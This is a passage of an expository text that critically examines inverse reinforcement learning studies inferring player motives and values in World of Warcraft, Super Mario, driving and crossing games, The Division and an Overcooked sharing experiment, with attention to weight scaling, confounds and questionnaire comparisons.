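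The 2018 model predicted 56.5% of players' moves correctly with the fitted weights. Its accuracy fell to 45.9% with all the weight on advancement, and to 52.5% when Wang and colleagues added random noise to the weights. A standard classifier that copied players' moves without using a reward scored 31.0%. This is fair evidence that the combined motives capture something that levelling alone does not. However, neither version of the paper compares the model with simply predicting that players will stay where they are, which could do well when the records are only ten minutes apart.

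Wang and colleagues' 2019 model scored 85.5%, but under a looser rule that counted a prediction as correct if the player made the predicted move within five time steps, or about 50 minutes. A forecaster with a 32% chance of being right at each of five independent steps would also score about 85.5%. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows why the two figures are not comparable. Three other IRL methods scored between 48.6% and 59.2% under the looser rule, so the new method predicted much better.

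The 2019 version also reports the inverse learning error, which was 13.2% for the most accurate model and between 19.6% and 22.1% for the other three methods. Calculating this error requires the true reward, which nobody knows for these players, so Wang and colleagues treated each method's weighting "as if it is correct" and counted only the error in estimating values. This means a method could have a low error even if its weights were completely wrong.

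### What 40% advancement means

Wang and colleagues describe the players' total motivation as 40% advancement, 10% competition and so on. These percentages depend on the units of each measure. If they had divided levelling speed by half the average speed instead of the average, every advancement score would have doubled, and a weight of 0.20 would describe the same trade-offs as 0.40 did. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, advancement would fall to about 25% and relationship would become the largest motive at about 27%, even though the players were the same.

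Rerunning the linear program on the doubled scores might change the trade-offs, because the requirement that the weights add up to 1 also depends on the units.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn about units and give an example of how weights can mislead. A driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, the supposedly more important value.

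An exchange rate, such as how many arena visits a player would give up to level 10% faster, would be easier to interpret than a percentage. It would stay the same if the units changed, although it would still depend on having chosen good measures. Comparisons between groups are also safer when they use the ratio of two weights. If priests give relationship more weight relative to advancement than warriors do, changing the units cannot reverse that order.

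Making the weights in the World of Warcraft model add up to 1 creates another problem, because a larger share for one motive has to mean a smaller share for something else. In Yee's survey, each motive has its own score, so a player can score high on several or none, and the three broad groups of motives (achievement, social and immersion) are almost uncorrelated. Wang and colleagues found that the weight on teamwork fell whenever the weight on advancement rose, and suggested that players who are busy levelling have less time for teamwork. That may be true, but the arithmetic alone could produce the same pattern. If players came to care more about levelling and just as much as before about teamwork, teamwork's share would still fall.

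### Guild membership and friendship

Players in guilds had larger weights on relationship and teamwork than other players, and smaller weights on advancement and escapism. Wang and colleagues note that these results agree with earlier studies of the game. But they measured relationship by time spent in a guild, so guild members would be expected to score higher on it. The comparison would be informative only if the measure of relationship did not depend on guild membership.

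Yee's questions suggest that guilds are a poor measure of the relationship motive. Yee measured it by asking about meaningful conversations, personal problems and support from online friends. Yee also asked about guilds, but wanting a serious guild focused on raids and loot correlated with advancement, and wanting a friendly, casual one correlated with socializing, a motive that Wang and colleagues left out.

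Many guild members also play alone. Engadget's *Massively multiplayer single player gaming* (2006) reported that 62% of World of Warcraft players were in guilds, but that 17.5% were in guilds with only one member. On average, players grouped with 11% of their guildmates for more than ten minutes. *Collective Solitude and Social Networks in World of Warcraft*, which analyses more than 300,000 characters, describes most players as surrounded by others but not necessarily playing with them. A player who is the only member of a guild would earn more relationship reward every day under the measure in the logs.

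It is also unclear how this reward could explain players' movements. Time in a guild passes at the same rate in every zone, so a player cannot earn more by moving. If the estimated relationship values had been the same for every zone, the linear program could have removed all the slack by putting all the weight on relationship, because a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal. The actual weight was 0.21, so the estimates must have differed between zones. Players who visit certain zones may stay in their guilds longer, or the neural network may have made errors, but neither would show that anyone chose a zone for the sake of friendship.

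Escapism has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues measured it by long sessions and consecutive days of play, but in Yee's survey, escapism's correlation with weekly hours was only 0.11. Among men, who made up most of the sample, advancement correlated more strongly with hours, at 0.20. A player in a long session is therefore at least as likely to want to level up as to escape from something.

### A new level cap

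Wang and colleagues also fitted separate weights for different periods. In November 2008, the Wrath of the Lich King expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the weight on advancement rose sharply. They treat this as a change in motivation.

A change in opportunity could explain it just as well. A player who had reached level 70 could not advance further, however much they wanted to. When the limit rose, the same desire could affect their behaviour again. Opportunity could also help explain the finding that players below level 50 gave advancement more weight than those at level 50 or above, since the higher group included players who had reached the limit.

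The expansion could have provided a much better test if Wang and colleagues had fitted the weights to the months before it and tried to predict what players would do afterwards. A reward that correctly predicted the rush to level 80 would have separated what players want from what the game allows. Refitting the weights after the rush shows only that a model with new weights can describe the new behaviour.

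Part of the rise may also come from counting characters instead of people. Wang and colleagues suggest that many players started second characters to try two new classes, the death knight and the shaman. In the logs, each second character looks like a new person who is intent on levelling. (The shaman cannot have been new on this server, because one of the sample records that Lee and colleagues print, from 1 January 2006, is of an orc shaman.)

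### Several rewards without a single total

Ordinary IRL assumes that a player combines all their motives into one total and picks the action with the highest total. The 2019 version uses a vector-valued reward, which gives each action a separate value for each motive. One action dominates another if it is at least as good for every motive and better for at least one. Wang and colleagues make only the weaker assumption that players don't choose dominated actions.

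For example, suppose a team quest brings 3 units of company and 1 of gold, a solo quest brings 4 units of gold but no company, and waiting at the quest board brings neither. Neither quest dominates the other, but both dominate waiting. A player may pick either quest without making a mistake, whatever their priorities.

This assumption is much more believable for people with mixed motives, but we can learn less from it about which motives they have. Suppose the five values of two actions vary independently and at random. A player who chooses between them by tossing a coin will pick an action that is worse on all five only once in 32 times, so about 97% of the player's choices will be undominated. With a single motive, the coin would pick the better action only half the time. Behaviour that satisfies the weaker assumption is therefore weak evidence that any of the five motives guides the player.

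Wang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a policy is undominated exactly when some set of weights makes it optimal. Many sets may do so, and they choose the one that best separates the recorded moves from the alternatives. This criterion is reasonable for prediction, but nothing in the players' behaviour shows that the chosen weights match their real priorities.

Some mixed motives can't be represented by any set of weights. Suppose one quest offers 10 units of company and no gold, another offers 10 units of gold and no company, and a third offers 4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the first two quests is worth 5 or more, while the third is worth only 4. A player who wants some company and some gold every evening may still choose the third. Alternating between the first two would bring more of both over time, but the player would be alone every other evening.

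Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate reward in the list tends to cause larger errors in their 2019 method than in methods that combine the rewards into a single total, because their method cannot compensate by giving that reward less weight. The choice of guild membership as a measure of friendship therefore matters more in their method.

### Slow questing and running into walls

Wang and colleagues' model has trouble explaining a player who spends hundreds of hours on solo quests but levels up slowly. The player may enjoy the quests, or may not know a faster way to level. In 2019, they wrote that the weaker assumption largely eases this problem. It does let the model treat slow questing as a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

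The five motives don't include enjoying quests. In Yee's survey, the pleasure of exploring and finding unusual quests belongs to discovery, which is not one of the five, and the logs don't record quests. They do record long sessions, which count as escapism, so the model could describe both the contented player and the confused one as escaping from real life. A game designer could learn more by showing the player a faster way to level. A player who switches to it probably hadn't known about it, and one who doesn't probably has some other reason for questing.

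The same confusion can arise in a much simpler game. In *Learning a Super Mario Controller from Examples of Human Play*, Zambetta, Luo and colleagues (2014) applied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to recordings of a skilled player playing a version of Super Mario. They warn that if someone runs into a wall ten times before jumping over it, the program may learn that the player prefers running into the wall and then do only that.

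Their results show how hard it is to read motives from the weights even when a program closely matches the player's feature totals.

| Feature | Player's total | Program's total | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right | 6.420 | 6.071 | −0.076 |
| Jumping | 1.739 | 1.751 | −0.607 |
| Stomping on and killing enemies | 9.346 | 9.420 | 0.489 |
| Being close to a shell | 9.842 | 9.865 | 0.013 |

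Zambetta and colleagues conclude that the player strongly prefers moving right and gives shells the highest priority. This fits the totals but not the weights, which imply that the player slightly dislikes moving right, strongly dislikes jumping and hardly cares about shells. The weights could be right, because a player has to jump to stomp on enemies and move right to finish the level, and might enjoy neither. But the algorithm is designed only to match the totals, so the negative signs may mean nothing.

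To test the program, Zambetta and colleagues showed 70 people clips of it and of the human player. About 26% agreed that the program's play was human-like, compared with about 66% for the human's. The program's score was close to the best result in a 2012 competition for human-like Mario programs. Agreement varied between groups of viewers, and Zambetta and colleagues suggest this was partly because one clip showed a nearly empty level.

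Whether a program's play looks human is a poor test of whether its reward is right, because it also depends on the program's skill and on what it can see. In earlier Mario competitions, a search algorithm planned its moves so perfectly that its play looked unnatural, even though most players share its goal of finishing the level. The learned program could see only a five-by-five grid around Mario, which often left out coins and flowers, and it never ate a flower, although the human player did. Viewers might judge such a program's play less human because of its limited view, even if its reward were correct.

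### When two values favour the same choice

One of the main weaknesses of the World of Warcraft study is that the researchers decided for themselves how to measure each motive. The 2026 work by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues addresses this by having experts compare pairs of action sequences and indicate how much better one serves a particular value. A neural network learns a reward for that value from the comparisons, and maximum-entropy IRL then estimates how much weight each person gives to each value. A researcher would no longer have to assume that time in a guild measures friendship. However, someone still has to list the values in advance, and the method assumes that everyone in the group understands them in roughly the same way.

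Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, so the researchers knew the true weights. In the first test, firefighters in a burning building balanced professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The method recovered all six combinations of weights to within about 0.002, even though it had learned the measures of the two values from comparisons.

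The second test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Simulated drivers chose routes according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The learned weights reproduced the drivers' choices, except for ties between equally good routes, but the weights themselves were often wrong. The table shows three of the ten drivers, with scores averaged over 1,000 sample trips.

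| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Learned weights | Average scores for fuel, comfort and time |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.798, −8.991, −4.819 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | −6.796, −8.993, −4.819 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | −6.766, −9.061, −4.813 |

The first driver doesn't care about fuel and the third doesn't care about time, but their routes have almost the same average scores because faster roads in the simulation also use less fuel. A driver who wants to save time therefore saves fuel too, and the learned weights make the first driver appear to care about fuel.

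The reward learned for the first driver would still make a decent route planner on this map. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of trips, the reward agreed with the driver's true preference 95% of the time. But if a new road were faster and used much more fuel, a planner using the learned weights might avoid it even though the driver would gladly take it.

Motives in World of Warcraft overlap in the same way, since a battleground visit earns both competition and teamwork reward. The study of that game also combined tens of thousands of players into one set of weights, which might not describe any of them. If half the players cared only about levelling and half only about friends, weights split evenly between the two would be wrong for everyone. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a partial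 remedy in which people are grouped by similar preferences and each group gets its own set of weights. Grouping would separate the players who care about levelling from those who care about friends, but it would not separate the first driver from the third, because those two behave almost identically. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to observe them on roads where saving time uses more fuel.

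## Learned rewards and questionnaires: a driving game and two online games

Wang and colleagues estimated how much five motives mattered to World of Warcraft players without asking them. For *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) recorded 47 students at Seoul National University playing a driving game and used adversarial IRL to infer a reward for each student. They also gave the students a questionnaire about impulsivity and compared the answers with the rewards.

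### The highway game

The player drives along a three-lane road full of slower cars, using the arrow keys to speed up, slow down and change lanes. The player earns (speed/10)² points each second, which is 16 points at a speed of 40 and 144 at the top speed of 120. A crash costs 200 points and ends the round. Otherwise, the round ends when the fuel runs out after 60 seconds.

Under these rules, reckless driving can earn more points than careful driving. Ten seconds at top speed followed by a crash earns 1,240 points, while a full minute at a speed of 40 earns 960, not counting a bonus for passing every car. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the recordings in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* and report that 72% of rounds ended in a crash.

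The questionnaire was the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, on which people rate how often they behave in various ways, from "rarely/never" to "almost always/always". Students with higher impulsivity scores tended to do worse in the game (correlation −0.46). If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the student with the worse game score in a random pair has the higher impulsivity score about 65% of the time. With only 47 students, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.66 to −0.20.

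The students also did two standard laboratory tests of impulsivity. In one, they chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. In the other, they pressed a key at one signal and held back at another. Scores on the two tests had correlations of 0.01 and 0.07 with the questionnaire, although the sample was too small to rule out true correlations of around 0.3.

It is unclear what the game score measures. Impulsive students drove hardly any faster than the others (0.08), left about as much room (0.08), and crashed only slightly more often (0.15). If anything, they overtook fewer cars (−0.35). A low score could come from hasty decisions, but also from poor concentration or little experience with games.

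### Which situations the rewards favoured

Lee and colleagues hoped the learned rewards would show how the impulsive students' driving differed. For each student, a neural network learned a reward from 11 features: the student's speed and lane and, for each lane, the speed of the cars and the distance to the nearest ones ahead and behind.

The learned model predicted the students' actions with an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.20 for random guessing among the five possible actions. The students did nothing about 78% of the time, so always guessing "no action" would score 0.78 if every moment counted equally. But Lee and colleagues show the accuracy for each action separately, so 0.64 is probably the average of those five figures. Always guessing "no action" would score only 0.20 on that average. The model was least accurate at predicting when students would slow down, which is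 a limitation in a study of impulsivity.

The average reward across students looks sensible. It was high for low to moderate speeds at a close to moderate distance from the car ahead, and extremely low for top speed right behind another car. More impulsive students had higher rewards for driving at top speed close behind another car and for driving fairly slowly when the car ahead was far away (correlations of 0.35 to 0.39). Lee and colleagues call both patterns apparently irrational.

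They also followed the reward from moment to moment. When students changed lanes to overtake, the reward from 1.8 to 1.2 seconds before the pass was higher for more impulsive students (correlation 0.46). There was no such link when students passed a car without changing lanes. Lee and colleagues conclude that impulsive players favour opportunities for risky overtaking. They also conclude that these players dislike having to brake just before a crash, but the correlation they report is positive (0.38), which would normally mean a higher reward.

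Some of these links may be due to chance. The analysis covered 196 correlations: 121 for combinations of speed and distance, 42 for moments around overtaking and 33 for moments before crashes. If impulsivity were unrelated to the rewards, about three of them would pass the threshold that Lee and colleagues used. Ten did, but they are not all independent, since four are from consecutive moments 0.2 seconds apart.

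Slow reactions could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose a player at top speed intends to brake 50 units behind a car that is travelling at 40. The gap closes at 80 units per second, so a player who reacts half a second late brakes only 10 units behind the car. If this happens often, an algorithm that doesn't allow for slow reactions may assign a higher reward to being that close, much as an observer who assumes a lander pilot knows the physics infers that the pilot doesn't mind crashing. Slow reactions explain the overtaking result less easily, because it appeared only when students changed lanes to pass.

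### What the reward added to the score

Lee and colleagues tested whether the rewards were more informative than simple measures of performance by using each to predict the questionnaire scores of students left out of the fitting. Predictions from five performance measures, mostly the game score, had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual scores. Predictions from three reward measures had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the performance measures did not improve them.

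This comparison favours the rewards. All five performance measures went into the first prediction, whether or not they had anything to do with impulsivity. The three reward measures went into the second because they had already correlated with impulsivity among the same 47 students, including those whose answers the program then had to predict. Their individual correlations were roughly 0.46, 0.38 and 0.38. Three measures that are unrelated to one another would together reach

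√(0.46² + 0.38² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.71

even if each had correlated with impulsivity purely by luck. A fairer test would choose the reward measures using some of the students and try them on others. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether the learned reward says more about a player's impulsivity than the score on the screen does.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards may not match what the players experienced as rewarding, and suggest checking them against brain activity. *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit* (Lee, Oh and Ahn, 2024), a preliminary study with ten people, did this. In the 12 seconds before and after overtaking, the average learned reward rose and fell with activity in three parts of the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards (correlations of 0.49 to 0.76). But excitement or effort could also peak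 around overtaking, and the match was not especially strong around crashes, where a player's sense of reward should drop sharply. The study is weak evidence that the learned reward tracks an experience of reward, and it can't show that the experience caused the driving.

### How far ahead people plan

Adversarial IRL normally assumes that people consider the whole future, but a driver about to hit another car may think only a second or two ahead. Kim and colleagues therefore let the depth of planning vary with the situation. They used recordings of the same 47 drivers and of 52 people playing another game, in which a pedestrian has 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. Players earn a bonus for the time left and lose 100, 500 or 1,000 points if a car hits the pedestrian, depending on the car's colour.

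The method trains several planners on one shared reward. In the crossing game, they add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and in the driving game over the next 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each planner uses a learned estimate for everything beyond that. Another network, called the router, then gives each depth *h* a probability in each situation, and the predicted behaviour is the weighted mixture

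P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

where πₕ is the policy of the planner with depth *h*. When a pedestrian on the road has a car right beside them, for example, the two shallower planners wait about 39% of the time and the two deeper ones about 23%. If the router gives the shallower pair a probability of 0.8, the mixture waits 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.23 ≈ 36% of the time, as people did.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on road layouts and traffic they had left out of training. The table shows how often each approach's most likely action matched what the person did.

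| Approach | Crossing game | Driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common action | 0.414 | 0.794 |
| Copy the person's actions, without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| Adversarial IRL with varying depth | 0.647 | 0.718 |

Varying the depth made adversarial IRL clearly more accurate in both games. In the crossing game, both versions did much better than always guessing "up", the most common action. But in the driving game, neither did as well as always guessing that the driver would do nothing.

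Accuracy is a harsh measure of these programs because people press no keys most of the time. Always predicting no keypress would therefore score well, even though a car driven that way wouldn't get far. Kim and colleagues also let the programs drive by themselves and compared how often they and the real drivers passed every car. The varying-depth program's rate differed from a person's by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the copying program. But people passed every car in only about 15% of rounds, so a program that never did so would be off by about 15 points.

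The reward changed little between the two versions of adversarial IRL, so the better predictions came mostly from the planners. In the crossing game, rewards from the two versions correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same version. In the driving game, the figures were about 0.86 and 0.83 to 0.87. The learned reward is therefore fairly stable, though it could still be wrong. Kim and colleagues treat it as a description of one person in one environment, not as the person's true reward.

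### Rewards that favour stepping into the road

The crossing game shows that a learned reward can be misleading when considered without its planner. Kim and colleagues sorted the situations into ten groups by whether the pedestrian was on a road and how close the nearest car was. In six of the ten, people waited more often than they moved up. Yet in all ten, the learned reward was higher for moving up than for waiting, even when a car was very close.

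This is partly because the reward for moving up covers only the step itself. A step toward the far side can be attractive even if it leads to disaster for the pedestrian a moment later, so a good planner takes that into account and waits.

The learned reward also doesn't have to include the danger. While training the planners, Kim and colleagues added a penalty for collisions, of up to 100 units, and a bonus for reaching the far side. Suppose moving up has a learned reward of 1 and waiting has a reward of 0, but moving up now carries a 5% chance of the worst collision. Moving up is then worth 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4, so the planner waits. Someone who looked only at the learned reward would conclude that this person prefers to move up even when a car is coming.

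The learned reward still contains some information about people's choices. For every participant, the reward for moving up relative to waiting tended to be higher in situations where that person moved up more often, with typical correlations of 0.55 to 0.61. But the researchers set the collision penalty themselves, so the results can't show how much each person minded collisions. A player who found being run over funny would get the same penalty as everyone else, and the learned part of the reward would have to compensate for it.

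### Anxiety, impulsivity and planning depth

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred planning depth with scores on two questionnaires. They expected anxiety to be related to how much a person's planning depth varies. They also expected the "motor" part of the Barratt scale, which concerns acting on the spur of the moment, to be related to how much the depth changes near a vehicle. They then repeated each analysis while holding the game score constant, which in effect compares people who played equally well.

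| Game | Depth measure | Questionnaire | Correlation | With score held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Variation in depth | Anxiety | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
| Crossing | Change near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Driving | Change near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | 0.290 (p = 0.048) | 0.423 (p = 0.003) |

The link with anxiety weakens when the score is held constant, so part of it may only reflect how well anxious people play. The link also depends on how long the researchers trained the router. They chose the training length partly because it gave consistent depth measures, but training for half as long predicted people's actions better and gave a correlation of only −0.13. When they simulated people whose mixture of depths never changed with the situation, they still found a correlation of −0.24. Anxious people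 may therefore differ in their usual mixture of depths rather than in how they adapt to the situation.

In the driving game, holding the score constant makes the link with impulsivity stronger. This could happen if changing depth more near other cars helps people score well, while impulsive people score badly for other reasons. The two effects would partly offset each other, making the link look weaker until the researchers compared people with equal scores.

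The change in planning depth is linked to impulsivity in both games, but with opposite signs. Kim and colleagues explain that people generally planned less far ahead near a vehicle when crossing and further ahead when driving, and that impulsive people did the same to a greater degree. The average changes in depth fit this explanation. They were −0.28 for the least impulsive third and −0.57 for the most impulsive third in the crossing game, and 0.40 and 0.93 in the driving game. But because the explanation covers both a positive and a negative result, it needs to be tested in a third game, with the direction predicted beforehand. The driving measure is also unreliable. When the researchers retrained the program on the same recordings, the new ranking of drivers by change in depth correlated with the old one at only about 0.2.

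These results also bear on the earlier study, because both used the same 47 drivers and the same questionnaire. Lee and colleagues held planning fixed and found that impulsive drivers had different rewards, while Kim and colleagues let planning vary and found that these drivers planned differently. Both could be true, but a driver who squeezes past another car because they enjoy it needs different advice from one who didn't think far enough ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between reward and planner. It would be useful to check whether impulsive drivers still have higher rewards for risky overtaking once the model allows their planning to vary.

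### Predicting the answers directly

A program that only needs to predict what people will say about themselves can learn from their answers, without inferring a reward. Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Your Gameplay Says It All*, using data from the online shooter *Tom Clancy's The Division*. They had the playing records of 298 people and each person's answers to a questionnaire about competence (a sense of mastery), autonomy (freedom to choose), relatedness (connection with others) and presence (feeling immersed in the game).

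Their program compared two players at a time and learned to predict which had the higher score. It used 30 features, such as hours played, missions completed, time spent in groups and style of play. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right about 80% of the time on players it wasn't trained on, and 92% to 94% of the time in the best of ten test groups. The 80% is the better guide to what a game company could expect, because each group had only about 30 players and some groups are bound to be easier to predict than others. Even 80% somewhat overstates the program's accuracy, because Melhart and colleagues left out pairs whose scores were nearly the same.

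This is still much better than the 65% that the highway score achieves for impulsivity. The program had the advantage of drawing on up to two years of play, compared with one laboratory session. It also learned from the answers themselves, so it didn't need a theory of how motives lead to actions. But if everyone who played in groups overstated how connected they felt, the program would learn to predict the overstatement. Rewards inferred by IRL can, at least in principle, conflict with what people say about themselves, which makes IRL more interesting as a check but also much harder to verify.

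The answers also differ from reward weights because they measure how much mastery or connection players felt in the game, not how much they wanted. Someone who played *The Division* mainly to make friends but made none would report low relatedness despite wanting it.

Yee, Ducheneaut and Nelson (2012) started from the questionnaire instead. In *Online gaming motivations scale*, they developed a shorter, three-factor measure of players' motives, using 2,072 people in the United States and 645 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and tested whether it predicted players' recorded behaviour in the game. Other research has found that achievement-oriented World of Warcraft players earn a larger share of their in-game achievements from fighting other players and from dungeon raids.

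A questionnaire can pass this kind of test with small effects. Among men in Yee's 2005 survey, the correlation between advancement and weekly hours was 0.20, which means that if two men differ in how much they care about advancement, the one who cares more also plays more about 56% of the time. This shows that the answers aren't meaningless, but the correlation is far too weak to infer one man's motives from his hours. Wang and colleagues couldn't test their weights even this way, because their logs included no answers from the players.

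### Why answers and behaviour often disagree

Weak links between questionnaires and behaviour are common in psychology. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that people's performance in a task where they had to stop an action they had already begun was largely independent of their self-reports. Most of the several explanations for such weak links don't require either measure to be wrong.

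One explanation is that questionnaires and laboratory tasks cover different things. A questionnaire asks how someone usually behaves over weeks or years. A laboratory task records a few minutes of behavior, often while the person is trying their best, and the result can depend on whether they slept well or the room is noisy. People who are careless with money may still concentrate hard when a researcher asks them to press a key.

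Another is random error in the measurements. Psychologists describe this by a measure's reliability, which is roughly how well it agrees with itself when repeated. Random error shrinks a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between impulsivity and performance is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the task, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.35. Low reliability is common in laboratory tasks partly because their designers wanted an effect that nearly everyone shows. A task that slows everyone by the same amount is nearly useless for telling people apart, even though it is excellent for studying how people stop an action.

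Lee and colleagues argue that more realistic tasks would help, and their results are some evidence for this. But realism doesn't always produce agreement. In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, people experienced a great height in virtual reality, and how much they sought thrills there was unrelated to their self-reported sensation seeking.

When a questionnaire and a behavioural measure disagree, either can be the better measure. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted relevant school outcomes better than a behavioural task did, and that teachers' answers predicted them best. But *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* found that people who said they were good at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at telling when their answers were right.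 This may be because some skills are hard to judge in oneself, especially for people who lack them.

A conflict between a learned reward and a questionnaire therefore doesn't show by itself which is wrong. Researchers need further evidence, such as what friends say about the person, what the person does in a new situation, or whether the same disagreement appears a month later.

### Impulsivity is not a value

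The Barratt scale measures how often people act in certain ways, not whether they want to, so even perfect agreement with it would not show that a learned reward reflects what someone values. A student may report often acting without thinking, drive that way, and wish they did neither. The questionnaire and the driving would agree because both record the same habit. Calling that habit a reward assumes the student was pursuing something, which neither measure establishes.

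The high reward before a risky overtaking manoeuvre might also mean different things for different students. One might feel a thrill that they would happily defend, while another might give in to a temptation and then regret it, as Alice does with donuts. The two could drive identically and give the same answers about how often they act on impulse.

To separate them, researchers could show the students recordings of their own overtaking and ask whether they had meant to pass so closely, whether they enjoyed it, and whether they would do it again for the same points. Higher learned rewards for the students who said yes would be evidence of a stated preference for close passing. This still wouldn't show that they would want a real car to pass so closely with a passenger in it, which is closer to what people consider when they judge an automated version of their own driving.

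## An Overcooked experiment on how much players value helping

Helping a stranger when it means giving something up is more plausibly a value than acting on impulse is. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to estimate how much two groups of people in the United States value helping, based on how they played a cooking game. They propose that machines could learn a community's values by watching its members, as children do.

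### Two unequal kitchens

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks work in neighbouring kitchens and have separate scores. Each has 60 seconds to deliver as many soups as possible, earning 10 points for each one. To make a soup, a cook puts three onions in a pot, then collects the soup in a bowl. The cook on the right has to walk much further for onions. The cook on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but then has less time to make soup.

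Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino players to share more because earlier research had found Latino culture to be more concerned with the group. Everyone played three rounds with a partner they didn't know was a program. In Rounds 1 and 3, the player had the easier kitchen, and the program signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2, they swapped sides, and the program left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the players and never helped the others.

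In Round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White players shared 0.14 (p < 0.001). The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the difference between the groups was less than half of either group's standard deviation. If sharing followed a bell curve, a random Latino player would share more than a random White player about 62% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because sharing can't fall below zero and many players must have shared very little. Group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between players.

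This pattern is common. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* and found that altruism, trust, patience and other preferences vary even more within countries than between them.

Part of the gap between the groups may also come from gender. Oliveira and colleagues found that men shared about 10% more than women in Round 1, an effect they describe as twice the size of the one for cultural group. Men made up 48% of the Latino players but only 22% of the White players. If men shared 0.10 to 0.20 more onions per soup, this imbalance would explain roughly 0.03 to 0.05 of the 0.10 gap. The gap was still significant after the researchers controlled for age, gender and politics, but they trained their programs on the uncorrected records.

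### From onions to a reward

The training data came from Round 1. Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings into 2,958 short trips, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Of these, 476 ended at the bridge.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the published sharing rates. The other 2,482 onions would make at most 827 soups, so players shared at least 0.58 onions per soup, while the published averages for the two groups imply about 0.18. The 476 shared onions are 16% of all onions, which is much closer to 0.18. The published rates may be shares of onions, or the averages may leave out players who gave onions away and delivered no soup.

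The experiment used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network received nine hand-chosen features. Five described the cook's position and direction, including the distances to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. The other four recorded whether an onion was on the bridge, in the pot, in the cook's hands or in the other cook's hands. The features did not include the scores or the calls for help, so the learned reward could not distinguish a wish to help from a wish to even up the scores or answer a call.

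Oliveira and colleagues trained four agents: one on the Latino players' trips, one on the White players' trips, one on sharing trips only and one on cooking trips only. To compare them, they rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

sharing ratio = average reward per step on sharing trips / average reward per step on cooking trips

The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking. Ranking the groups by learned reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by behaviour.

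The size of the ratio is less meaningful, because potential shaping can change it. Suppose a trip to the bridge and a trip to the pot each take two steps, with rewards of 0 and 0.6 for the bridge and 0 and 1 for the pot. The average rewards are 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.6. Now suppose 0.2 of reward moves from just after the onion reaches the bridge to the moment it arrives. If we ignore discounting, the total reward and the best way to play stay the same, but the average for the trip to the bridge rises to 0.4 and the ratio rises to 0.8.

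### New kitchens and a new task

A learned reward is more useful than a copy of someone's actions if it also works in new situations. Oliveira and colleagues first tested their learned rewards in six rearranged kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had a higher sharing ratio than the White-trained agent in all six.

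This shows that the difference between the two rewards doesn't depend on one floor plan. But nobody observed people in the new kitchens, so the test can't show whether the agents shared as often as Latino or White players would have.

The other test replaced onions with money. One agent starts with 5 units and another with 2. At every step, each loses 1 unit or, 20% of the time, 2 units. The first agent occasionally receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the second occasionally receives 2. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

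The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step when it has money, and loses 1 whenever its balance falls to zero. It also earns a reward when the other agent has money, and the size of this reward comes from the cooking game. In a simplified case, a donation gives the other agent one more step with money but may leave the donor with none for one step. The donor would then lose 2 (the reward of 1 plus the penalty of 1), so donating is worthwhile if the chance of this is less than half the reward for the other agent having money.

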